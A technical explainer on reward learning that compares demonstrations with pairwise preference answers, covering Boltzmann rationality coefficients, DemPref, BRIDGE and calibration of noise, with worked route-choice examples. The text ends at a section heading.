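# Weighting demonstrations against pairwise preferences in reward learning

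## What a demonstration and a preference answer each say about a reward

Reward learning uses machine learning to infer what people want from a system by observing what those people do or choose. The alternative, writing the goal by hand as a formula, is hard for most practical tasks. Two common kinds of human feedback are demonstrations, in which a person does the task as an example for the system, and preference answers, in which a person picks the better of two attempts. Robotics researchers use both, as do language model developers, who pay people to write example answers and to choose between pairs of answers.

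A demonstration shows a whole course of behaviour, but people often perform badly when demonstrating. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this partly to the difficulty of operating a robot from a distance and the limits of human cognition. A preference answer is usually easier to give but carries little information. A system that receives both therefore needs a rule for weighting them, especially when they conflict. Most proposed rules start from the same model of how a person's feedback depends on what the person wants.

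### Rewards, trajectories and choice sets

Suppose a navigation system has to learn which way a woman likes to drive from home to her office. Each complete drive is a trajectory, a sequence of states (where the car is) and actions (turn left, go straight on). The system has to infer her reward function, which assigns a number to each trajectory, higher for the drives she likes better. A common simplification makes the reward a weighted sum of measurable features, such as minutes on the road and number of motorway junctions, so that only the weights are unknown. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use this simplification for a robot arm and a simulated car in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The woman gives a demonstration when she drives to work with the system recording, and a preference answer when the system displays two routes and she taps the one she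 likes better.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and preference answers as choices from a set of options, the choice set. For a preference answer, the set is the two options that the system displayed. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory that the person could have produced. Nobody writes that set out, so the system has to assume what is in it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

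The choice set limits what a piece of feedback can reveal about the reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot walks to a goal near a rug. Both trajectories in their pairwise comparison end at the goal, so the person's answer rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug but leaves open whether reaching the goal matters. A demonstration is also evidence about the goal, because the person chose it over trajectories that end somewhere else.

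### The Boltzmann choice model

People do not always pick the best option. The standard way to account for this is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every option is equally probable, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. Jeon and colleagues derive this model by assuming that a person settles for an option that is good enough. Among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so using it adds the fewest further assumptions about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

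For a preference answer, write ξ₁ for the chosen trajectory, ξ₂ for the rejected one and β_P for the coefficient of preference answers. The model gives

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂ | r) = exp(β_P r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β_P r(ξ₁)) + exp(β_P r(ξ₂))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It uses only the difference between the two rewards. If one route's reward is 2 higher than the other's, the driver picks that route 88% of the time when β_P is 1 and 55% of the time when β_P is 0.1.

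For a demonstration ξ, with its own coefficient β_D, the numerator has the same form and the denominator runs over the whole set Ξ of possible trajectories:

P(ξ | r) = exp(β_D r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β_D r(ξ′)), summing over every ξ′ in Ξ.

That sum usually has far too many terms to compute, and much of the technical work on learning from demonstrations is on approximating it.

There is also a version that goes action by action. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use it because a person in a world with chance events cannot select a whole trajectory in advance. If roadworks close route 1 and the driver turns off onto route 3, she has not chosen route 3 over route 1. So they treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one in each state s that the person reaches:

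The probability of a demonstration ξ given a reward r is P(ξ | r) = ∏ [exp(β_D Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β_D Q(s, b))], where the product is over the steps (s, a) of ξ and the sum is over every action b available to the demonstrator in state s.

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" Q, which adds a bonus for keeping later actions varied. The driver's choice at the roadworks is now judged against the turnings that were open at that moment.

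### One posterior from both sources

Both formulas are likelihoods: they give the probability of the feedback if the reward were r. If the items of feedback are independent once the reward is given, the learner can multiply the likelihoods together, and Bayes' rule turns the product into a posterior, the probability of each candidate reward in the light of all the feedback:

P(r | feedback) ∝ P(r) × (product of the demonstration likelihoods) × (product of the preference likelihoods).

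Jeon and colleagues write this product for any mixture of feedback types and let each item have its own coefficient. Multiplying the terms treats the items as independent, which is a substantial assumption. If a driver takes the same road on five mornings out of habit, the product includes them as five separate choices, though the driver hardly made that many.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

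log P(r | feedback) = log P(r) + β_D × (total reward of the demonstrations) + β_P × (total reward of the chosen options) − (the logarithms of all the denominators) + a constant.

Each β multiplies the rewards from its own source, so it acts as that source's weight, though it is not quite a plain multiplier because the denominators also contain the βs. If the model is right, the noise in each source determines how much a demonstration should count against a preference answer, and nobody has to choose the weighting separately.

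Bıyık and colleagues build their robot-learning method, DemPref, on this posterior. They form an initial belief about the reward weights from the demonstrations, then multiply it by the likelihood of each preference answer. They set β_D to 0.02 unless they state otherwise. Their standard formula for preference answers has no coefficient, which amounts to setting β_P to 1, so a unit of reward in a demonstration moves the sum one-fiftieth as far as a unit of reward in a chosen option. Their expression for the initial belief also omits the denominator over all trajectories. This makes the belief easy to compute, but it no longer penalizes a candidate reward for rating the trajectories the person passed over as highly as the demonstrated ones.

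### Four routes and two hypotheses

Suppose a driver has four routes to the office, and a system is considering two hypotheses about her reward. Hypothesis A gives route 1 a reward of 2 and the other three routes 0. Hypothesis B gives route 2 a reward of 2 and the others 0. The system starts by assigning the two hypotheses equal probability. It records her driving route 1. Later it shows her routes 1 and 2 side by side, and she taps route 2.

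Under A the probability of the demonstration is exp(2β_D) / (exp(2β_D) + 3), and under B it is 1 / (exp(2β_D) + 3). The denominators are equal, because each hypothesis has one good route and three indifferent ones, so the ratio is exp(2β_D). The demonstration therefore adds 2β_D to the log-odds for A, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by that of B. The preference answer has probability 1 / (1 + exp(2β_P)) under A and exp(2β_P) / (1 + exp(2β_P)) under B, and it subtracts 2β_P. Altogether,

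log-odds for A = 2β_D − 2β_P.

With equal coefficients, the drive and the tap cancel, and the system returns to its starting odds. If her driving is much noisier than her tapping, with β_D = 0.1 and β_P = 1, the log-odds of hypothesis A are −1.8, which is a probability of about 14%. At these coefficients, it takes ten independent drives along route 1 to offset one tap.

The two items cancel partly because the learner considers only two hypotheses. Under a third hypothesis, C, routes 1 and 2 are both worth 2 and the others 0. If the learner starts with equal belief in all three and both coefficients are 1, A and B still tie at about 22% each, but C has 56%, because a driver who likes both routes would naturally drive one and tap the other. With β_D = 0.1 and β_P = 1, B leads with 55%, C has 36% and A has 9%. So a contradiction between the sources can be evidence for a reward that neither item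 suggests by itself, if that reward is among the learner's candidates.

The assumed choice set matters just as much. In the comparison of A and B alone, a driver who has never heard of routes 2 and 4 is choosing between routes 1 and 3. At β_D = 1, a learner that assumes she had all four options takes her drive along route 1 as evidence for A at odds of 7.4 to 1. The odds should be about 1.8 to 1, since under B she was indifferent between the two routes she knew. The learner wrongly counts her drive as a rejection of route 2. This error can't occur with the preference answer, because both options were on the screen.

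### Noise and the scale of the reward

In the formulas for pairs and for whole trajectories, β appears only as a multiplier of the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing both coefficients by ten leaves every probability unchanged. For example, rewards of 2 with β_D = 0.1 and β_P = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 20 with β_D = 0.01 and β_P = 0.1. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a person has mild preferences and chooses carefully or has strong preferences and chooses carelessly.

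Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, meet this ambiguity when they infer from pairwise choices how a user trades off several qualities of a text. They write the noise as a temperature, the reciprocal of β, and show that the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the reward weights divided by the temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025)

 reports the same trouble with players in competitive games: if one pair of rewards and temperature explains their play, so does every pair scaled up or down by a common factor. An analyst who assumes the wrong temperature then recovers rewards of systematically the wrong size, according to *Blind Inverse Game Theory*.

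Demonstrations can reveal the product of β_D and the reward, and preference answers can reveal the product of β_P and the same reward. Dividing one product by the other removes the reward and leaves β_D / β_P, so when the scale of the reward is unknown, the data can fix only the ratio of the two coefficients. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove the corresponding result for several people who answer the same comparison. If one person picks the better option 88% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time, the first has a coefficient about five times the second's, whatever the gap in reward between the options. Finding the coefficients themselves requires knowing that gap. Their theorem covers only comparisons, but the same algebra applies to demonstrations if the learner has the correct choice set for them. It applies less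 neatly to the soft Q of Ghosal and colleagues, because the bonus for variety does not grow with the reward.

The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention. Shen and colleagues require the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so sufficiently varied comparisons also determine the temperature. Bıyık and colleagues require the weight vector to have a length of at most one, which caps the scale without fixing it. Once the scale is fixed, the absolute size of the coefficients matters again. In the four-route example, the good route is worth exactly 2, and dividing both coefficients by ten raises the probability of hypothesis A from 14% to 46% because the learner then treats all the feedback as nearly random.

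Setting β to 1 by default is therefore a stronger assumption than it looks. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work often left β out, which sets it to 1, or used one fixed value for every type of feedback. Shen and colleagues use a set-up in which no two options can differ in reward by more than one. There, β = 1 would keep every predicted choice probability between 27% and 73%, however decisive the user is. A designer who leaves out both coefficients also assumes that their ratio is 1, meaning that a driver is exactly as reliable when demonstrating as when answering preference questions. Measuring the noise, for instance with calibration feedback, replaces that assumption with an estimate.

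Some ambiguity remains even when β is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that Boltzmann-distributed action choices determine the reward only up to two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds bonuses and penalties along the way that cancel out in any comparison of actions. The other kind shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average reward the same. These ambiguities don't come from noise, and no choice of coefficients removes them.

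### Three quantities that share the name "weight"

People who ask how much weight demonstrations should get may mean any of three quantities. One is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person giving a particular kind of feedback picks the better option. It has a true value, at least if the Boltzmann model holds and the scale of the reward is fixed, so a designer can get it wrong.

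A loss coefficient is a multiplier that a designer puts on the whole demonstration term or the whole preference term of a training objective. It sets how far training sacrifices the fit to one dataset for the fit to the other. Between hypotheses A and B, changing the coefficient has the same effect as changing β, because the denominators cancel. They do not cancel between A and C, so the effects differ. At β_D = 3, one drive along route 1 favours A over C at odds of about 2 to 1, since under C the driver would have taken route 2 half the time. Doubling β_D to 6 treats each demonstration as more reliable but leaves the odds at about 2 to 1, because her modelled error rate is already close to zero. A loss coefficient of 2 instead counts each demonstration twice, which raises the odds to about 4 to 1.

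The budget share is the fraction of the money or labels that goes to each kind of feedback. It determines how much of each kind is collected, but not how much weight each gets in training. Suppose a demonstration takes twenty minutes of a person's time and a preference answer takes one. Splitting forty minutes equally then yields one demonstration and twenty answers. If the training objective adds up the items, the answers contribute twenty terms and the demonstration one, but if it averages within each source, the demonstration gets as much weight as all the answers together.

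The choice of which feedback to buy depends on both its price and its reliability. Freedman and colleagues give every source of feedback a rationality coefficient and a cost. In their case study of vaccine testing, where medical tests take the place of human teachers, a symptom survey has a coefficient of 0.36 and costs $1.20, while a laboratory RT-PCR test has a coefficient of 2.54 and costs $62. The laboratory test is about seven times as reliable by this measure and about fifty times as expensive, so its reliability alone is not enough to decide whether to order it. Bıyık and colleagues also treat the two separately, by modeling noise in the likelihood and subtracting the cost of a question from the information they expect its answer to provide. Knowing which split of the budget works best is therefore not enough to infer the price or reliability of each kind of feedback. A team might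 sensibly spend most of its money on demonstrations because nothing else covers the task, and still give each one a low β because people perform the task badly.

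## Demonstrations first, preferences afterwards

If demonstrations are broad but people perform them badly, a learner can use them early and give them little weight. A few demonstrations provide a rough belief about the reward, which preference questions then refine. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) built the first version of DemPref on this idea in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

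They argue for this order because preference questions are slow to find the right region of possible rewards. A learner that begins with no demonstrations has to consider every possible reward, and it learns from each answer only how two trajectories compare. Demonstrations locate the region quickly, but too roughly to settle the details. Preference questions about fine differences then narrow the reward down quickly and accurately.

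### From demonstrations to a first belief

In DemPref, the reward of a trajectory ξ is ω · Φ(ξ). Φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as a robot gripper's average distance from its goal, and ω lists the unknown weights of those features. At the start, every weight vector of length at most one is equally likely. The method then proceeds in three steps.

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the learner computes a first belief, b₀(ω) ∝ exp(β_D ω · ΣΦ(ξ)), summing over the demonstrations.
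2. The learner looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative under its current belief, and shows them to the person.
3. The person picks one. The learner multiplies its belief by the Boltzmann probability of that answer and returns to step 2, unless the next question would cost more than it is worth.

The formula in step 1 lacks the Boltzmann denominator. The missing term depends on ω, so dropping it changes how each demonstration moves the belief. With the full formula, one demonstration changes the logarithm of the belief at a rate of

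β_D (Φ(ξ) − the average features the model expects from a person with weights ω).

The gradient from the demonstration shrinks as the expected behaviour comes to resemble the demonstration. Without the denominator, this gradient is β_D Φ(ξ) for every ω, so its direction and size stay the same.

Omitting the denominator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three routes to the office take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and a driver takes the shortest. The only feature is minutes on the road, and its weight is either +1 (she likes long drives) or −1 (she likes short ones). At β_D = 0.02, the full formula gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that she likes short drives. Without the denominator, the odds are 2.2 to 1 that she likes long drives, because the 20-minute route has a higher reward under the positive weight than under the negative one. Measuring each route against the 30-minute average restores the right answer.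 The omission does little harm when β_D is small and the features are zero for an average trajectory, so a designer who uses DemPref's formula should check where each feature's zero point is.

Omitting the denominator also changes β_D from a measure of the demonstrator's reliability into a plain multiplier on the demonstrations, so one demonstration at β_D = 0.2 has exactly the same effect as ten identical demonstrations at 0.02. In the full model, a very large β_D would describe a perfect demonstrator, and the learner would keep every reward under which the demonstration was the best available trajectory. In DemPref's formula, a very large β_D makes the learner certain of the single weight vector that points in the same direction as the demonstration's features, even though there may be no reason to think that this is the true one. A designer therefore can't simply set β_D to the demonstrator's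 measured reliability.

Bıyık and colleagues, who developed DemPref further, set the multiplier by hand. They usually use 0.02 but raise it to 0.2 in an experiment where the demonstration is free of human error, and they leave preference answers at an implicit 1. Palan and colleagues' model includes a separate coefficient for preference answers, but their approximation for a choice between two trajectories omits it. The designer of a DemPref system therefore sets the relative weight of the two sources by judgement, and later preference answers do not correct it.

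### Choosing questions that a person can answer

Palan and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, an established method at the time. It picks the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the belief before the learner rescales the belief to add up to one. For two options, the expected amount is

1 − P(first option)² − P(second option)²,

where each P is the learner's own prediction, averaged over all the rewards it still considers possible. This is largest, at 0.5, when the learner predicts each answer with probability one half.

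An answer can be unpredictable because the learner doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person has no reason to prefer either option. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with two identical trajectories maximises the volume removal objective, even though the answer reveals nothing. They add that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at a more useful one. Even then, the method tends to offer two options that are hard to choose between. In their example, a robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

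Information gain separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward:

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The second term is high when the person would find the choice hard.

The four routes from the previous section show the difference between volume removal and information gain. Under hypothesis A only route 1 has value, under hypothesis B only route 2 does, and each hypothesis has probability one half. For a question comparing routes 3 and 4, which are worthless under both hypotheses, the predicted answer is 50–50. The predicted answer is also 50–50 for routes 1 and 2, but only because the true hypothesis is unknown. Volume removal scores both questions at 0.5, whereas the information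 gain at β_P = 1 is zero for routes 3 and 4 and 0.47 bits for routes 1 and 2.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users for each. Information gain learned faster on all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving and a robot tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on every task (p < 0.005). On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that information gain had produced (p < 0.05).

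The result matters for the weighting because a person's error rate depends on both the person and the questions. In the Boltzmann model, even a careful person answers almost at random when two options are nearly tied. If preference answers look unreliable, the learner may be asking bad questions. Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", which further reduced wrong answers and meant that a pair of identical trajectories could no longer be the best question under volume removal.

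### Testing the theorem on order

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations should come first. According to their theorem, a learner that collects demonstrations and then chooses questions by information gain learns at least as much about the reward as one that does the two in reverse. Write D for the demonstrations, q* for the answers to questions chosen with knowledge of D, and q̃ for the answers to questions chosen without it. I stands for information about the reward. The proof is three lines long:

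I(D and q*) = I(D) + I(q*, once D is known)

≥ I(D) + I(q̃, once D is known)

= I(D and q̃).

The first and last lines split a total into parts. The last line also requires that the demonstrations be the same whenever they are collected, so Bıyık and colleagues restrict the theorem to passively collected demonstrations, where the robot only records. Waiting to collect demonstrations may help if people demonstrate better after watching the robot's trajectories, or if the robot can use the preference answers to choose a revealing situation in which to request a demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the best order among several actively chosen sources may depend on how informative and how costly each one is.

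The argument depends on the middle line. It holds for a single question because the learner that has D picks the question that gives the most information given D. It isn't guaranteed to hold for several questions because DemPref is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it, and the resulting series may not be the best one.

The literature gives reason to doubt the step. *Asking Easy Questions* contains a theorem that a greedy series of questions comes close to the best one. The proof relies on submodularity, which means that a question adds less the more questions are already in the set. That property covers sets of questions fixed in advance, but DemPref's next question depends on the last answer. In the later journal paper, a few lines after the order theorem, Bıyık and colleagues concede that, for this reason, greedy information gain has no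 such guarantee. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, also note that the greedy approach need not come within any constant factor of the best policy. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, had described extreme cases in which the goal is to find out which class of hypotheses contains the truth, and several tests are far more useful together than each looks alone. A learner that judges the tests one at a time passes them over.

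Those results compare greedy learners with ideal ones, whereas the theorem compares two greedy learners. A small example shows that the middle line can fail there too. Suppose a driver likes either short or long drives, and either motorways or back roads, with all four combinations equally probable. The system may ask two of the following three questions, and she answers without error:

- a short drive or a long one, on the same kind of road;
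- a motorway or a back road, for the same length of drive;
- a short motorway drive or a long back-road drive.

A driver who likes short drives and motorways will take the short motorway drive in the last question, and a driver with the opposite tastes will reject it. If she likes short drives and back roads, or long drives and motorways, her choice depends on which taste is stronger. In those cases, the system gives a 52% chance that she takes the short motorway drive.

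Without a demonstration, the predicted answers to the questions about length and road type each split 50–50, and those to the combined question split 51–49. The system asks about length and road type, and gains 2 bits of information. Suppose instead that she first demonstrates a short back-road drive on a day when the only alternative was a long motorway drive. The probability that she likes short drives and back roads rises from 25% to 30%, and the probability that she likes long drives and motorways falls from 25% to 20%. The questions about length and road type now split 55–45, but the combined question still splits 51–49, so the greedy system asks it first.

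That is a mistake, because the combined answer overlaps with both of the others, and the best follow-up depends on it. If she picks the short motorway drive, the system should ask about road type, where the expected split is now 69–31. If she picks the long back-road drive, it should ask about length, where the expected split is 71–29. On average the follow-up adds only 0.88 bits, for a total of 1.88. Asking about length and road type would have yielded 1.99 bits on top of the demonstration. By symmetry, the figures would be the same if she had taken the long motorway drive instead. In this example the system learns more if it chooses its questions before it sees the demonstration.

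The theorem therefore doesn't hold in general for a greedy learner that asks several questions. It would hold for a learner that planned the whole series perfectly, because such a learner could always ignore the demonstration and ask what it would have asked anyway. But planning that far ahead is computationally intractable in general, which is why DemPref is greedy. The loss in the example is only about a tenth of a bit (1.88 bits instead of 1.99), and a learner with a rough idea of the reward should usually ask better questions than one without. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, but it depends on a sound β_D, and some researchers argue that the order should be reversed when demonstrators are noisy enough.

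### What the DemPref experiments found

Palan and colleagues first tested whether a demonstration helps in three simulated tasks: driving on a motorway (Driver), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot arm (Fetch). A program that tried to maximize the true reward produced the demonstrations, and simulated users answered preference questions, which the learner chose by volume removal. Palan and colleagues measured success by how closely the direction of the inferred weights matched that of the true weights.

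| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions without a demonstration, for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 questions. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because Palan and colleagues ran each condition only eight times.

More demonstrations did not always help. Starting with three instead of one improved learning on Lunar Lander and, for roughly the first ten questions, on Driver. On Fetch, three demonstrations did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce on Fetch. Several poor demonstrations concentrate the belief on the wrong reward functions, which the preference answers then have to correct.

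DemPref's formula makes this worse. It adds the demonstrations together, so three of them at β_D = 0.02 have as much influence as their average would at 0.06. A designer could offset that by dividing β_D by the number of demonstrations, but this would ignore the extra evidence when the demonstrations are good. Palan and colleagues instead recommend a single demonstration, which helped on all three tasks.

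A variant of DemPref called iterated correction is meant to limit the harm from a poor demonstration. The learner includes the demonstration in the next question alongside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the following question. To match 10 questions with iterated correction on Lunar Lander, ordinary DemPref needed about 20 questions with a deliberately poor demonstration and about 15 with a good one. On Driver, it needed well over 25 with the poor demonstration and about 20 with the good one. So a poor demonstration does less harm if the person can later rank something else above it.

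In the user study, 15 participants taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They gave demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. Each participant trained it once with five demonstrations alone and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 preference questions. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts because the two methods reached similar accuracy with a simulated user. After watching the arm carry out what it had learned, participants judged that the DemPref version did the task better and preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.0201 for both).

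Some robots trained on demonstrations alone never tried to reach the goal because the learner had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test layouts. Although many participants had struggled with the controls, they did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), partly because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The study is good evidence that replacing four awkward demonstrations with 15 questions helps. But it did not test questions alone or the reverse order, so it can't show that demonstrations should come first.

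Bıyık and colleagues tested the order directly in simulation, comparing three learners across four tasks with 100 runs each. The first received a demonstration and then asked 15 questions. The second chose its questions without the demonstration, and after each answer the researchers measured how well it would have done with the demonstration added to its belief. The third had no demonstration. The demonstration was the trajectory from a large pool that was best for the simulated user. This experiment used β_D = 0.2.

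The learner that started with the demonstration was consistently the most accurate, but only slightly ahead of the learner that received it later. Both did far better than the learner without one, especially when they had asked few questions. Bıyık and colleagues used a single demonstration because the difference between the two orders became very small with more demonstrations. Their demonstration was also free of human error, which favours relying on it early.

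### A limit on the search instead of a prior

The DemPref experiments do not show how much an additional demonstration helps the preference stage. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) addresses this question with a method called BRIDGE. Like DemPref, BRIDGE learns from demonstrations first and preference answers afterwards, but it uses the demonstrations to decide which policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) to consider.

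BRIDGE first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and estimates how the environment responds to actions. It then discards every policy whose Hellinger distance from the imitating policy exceeds a certain radius. Hellinger distance runs from 0, for policies that produce identical distributions of trajectories, to 1, for policies that never produce the same trajectory. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors.

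The learner then compares pairs of the remaining policies. In round t it picks the pair, π₁ and π₂, with the highest value of

γ_t × ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖ + B(π₁) + B(π₂).

φ(π) is the average feature list of policy π. The distance between the two lists gives more weight to differences in directions that earlier comparisons have explored little. A large first term therefore means that the learner cannot confidently predict which policy the person would prefer. The factor γ_t reflects how uncertain the estimated reward weights are. B(π) is larger for a policy that visits parts of the environment where the learner has little data, and the demonstrations count towards that data. After each answer, the learner updates its reward estimate and drops the policies that can no longer be the best.

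BRIDGE uses the demonstrations as a hard limit, so no number of preference answers can bring back a policy outside the boundary. DemPref's prior only makes some rewards improbable, and enough answers can make them probable again. BRIDGE has no β_D to set, because the radius of the boundary determines how much weight the demonstrations get.

Macuglia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret over T rounds of preference questions is at most of the order of

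√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ_min),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The regret in each round is how far the two compared policies fall short of the best one on average. γ_min is the probability of the rarest state and action that the expert ever visits at a given step. As n grows with T fixed, the bound falls towards zero, because all the policies inside a tight boundary behave much like the expert. The fall is slow at first. For 200 rounds, going from 20 to 200 demonstrations roughly halves the first term, and 2,000 demonstrations bring it down to a fifth.

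The proof assumes that the demonstrator is the optimal policy. The boundary also excludes nothing until there are a very large number of demonstrations. One test environment is a grid with 16 squares, five actions and ten steps per episode. With 1,000 demonstrations and 90% confidence, the published formula gives a radius of more than 30, although no two policies can be more than 1 apart. The radius would drop below 1 only after more than a million demonstrations. For a working system, someone therefore has to choose a much smaller radius than the theory supports.

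The choice of radius affected the results on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm and one of two continuous tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. With a large radius, BRIDGE performed much like a learner that used only preference answers. Shrinking the radius improved performance until the boundary excluded the best policies and the learner could no longer recover. BRIDGE therefore still has to weight demonstrations against preferences, through its choice of radius.

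With the chosen settings, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than imitation or preference learning alone on both Reacher and Ant, a four-legged walker. Macuglia and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. The demonstrations came from trained programs, 20 of them for Reacher and 30 for Ant, and the true reward determined every preference answer.

These experiments test the general idea more than the algorithm in the proof. For the continuous tasks, Macuglia and colleagues replaced the Hellinger distance with a simpler distance between average features and left out the learned model of the environment. They built the pool of candidate policies by adding small and large amounts of random noise to the imitating policy. They also tried choosing pairs by uncertainty, but comparing the current best guess with a random alternative worked slightly better, so they used random alternatives for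 the reported results. The MuJoCo results therefore support restricting the search with demonstrations, but provide little evidence about the uncertainty-weighted objective.

On the 16-square grid, Macuglia and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes in the demonstrations. They replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and measured the share of policies left inside the boundary, averaged over 100 runs.

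| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean demonstrations, increasing their number from 80 to 1,000 shrank the search by a further factor of more than three. With 10% random actions, the same increase made almost no difference, and with 20%, the boundary excluded hardly anything with either number of demonstrations. On this grid, additional demonstrations were useful only when the demonstrator made no mistakes, although the regret bound implies that they are always useful.

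## Measuring the noise in each kind of feedback and weighting by it

DemPref and BRIDGE both fix the influence of demonstrations before there is any evidence of how well the person demonstrates. Ghosal and colleagues argue that neither a fixed order nor a default weight is safe. They recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, from data on the people who give it, and leaving the weighting to the posterior. A careless demonstrator then gets a low β_D, so her demonstrations have little influence.

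### Every kind of feedback as a noisy choice

The proposal rests on a framework that Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice. A kind of feedback fits the framework if it has a choice set and a grounding function, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. In demonstrations and preference answers the options are already trajectories, so the grounding function maps each option to itself. When a person can switch off a robot, the options are to press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the robot's planned trajectory, and pressing the button stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops at that moment and stays where it is. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that the person rates stopping above the planned trajectory. Jeon and colleagues treat physical corrections, spoken instructions and praise in the same way.

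Researchers still use the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to select informative feedback across several environments.

Once every kind of feedback has a likelihood, a learner can calculate which kind would be most informative and ask for that. Jeon and colleagues tried this with demonstrations and comparisons on eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing, where the reward depended on the colour of each square. Averaged over 50 true rewards, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later, which is the order DemPref uses.

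But the simulated people in this experiment made no mistakes. After each response, the learner discarded every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available, as the Boltzmann model does when β is infinite. The scoring also favoured demonstrations slightly. The learner judged a demonstration by the average number of rewards that would remain after it, and a comparison by the number that would remain after the worse of its two possible answers. So the experiment supports starting with demonstrations when people demonstrate perfectly, but it did not test noisy demonstrators.

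### Fitting β when the reward is known

Ghosal and colleagues measure noise with calibration feedback. They give the person a known reward r′, collect her responses, and choose the β that makes those responses most probable:

β̂ = the value of β that maximizes Σ [β r′(choice) − log Σ exp(β r′(option))],

where the outer sum runs over the responses and the inner sum over the options in each choice set. For comparisons, the best β is the one at which the model predicts the same average reward as the person actually achieved. For demonstrations, they replace r′ with the soft Q-values from the action-by-action model. These also depend on β, but there is still only one number to search for.

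Suppose a researcher asks a driver to pretend that route 1 is worth 2 and every other route is worth 0, then shows her 20 comparisons between route 1 and another route. If she picks route 1 in 17 of them, the estimate is β̂ = ln(17/3) / 2 = 0.87, with a standard error of about 0.31. If she picks it all 20 times, the estimate is infinite. A driver whose true β is 1 would pick route 1 every time in about 8% of such tests, so a designer who calibrates on a few easy comparisons needs an upper limit or a prior on β.

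Ghosal and colleagues collected five responses to each of four calibration rewards, then five for the unknown reward. Calibration therefore took four times as much feedback as the inference it served. This can still be worthwhile if the same coefficient remains valid for many later rewards, but they did not count the extra responses against the fitted learner in their experiments.

The test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours and a goal in one corner. The reward assigned a value to each colour, and the learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues included emergency stops, where the person sees a planned trajectory and chooses the step at which to end it. They compared three learners:

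- the default learner assumed β = 1;
- the fitted learner used β̂ from calibration;
- the oracle knew the true β.

The score was normalized regret, which is 0 for a policy as good as the best one and 1 for one no better than random. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted learner had much lower regret than the default learner for all three kinds of feedback and came close to the oracle. When the person was more reliable than the default learner assumed, the three learners performed about equally well.

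### Why overestimating β does more harm

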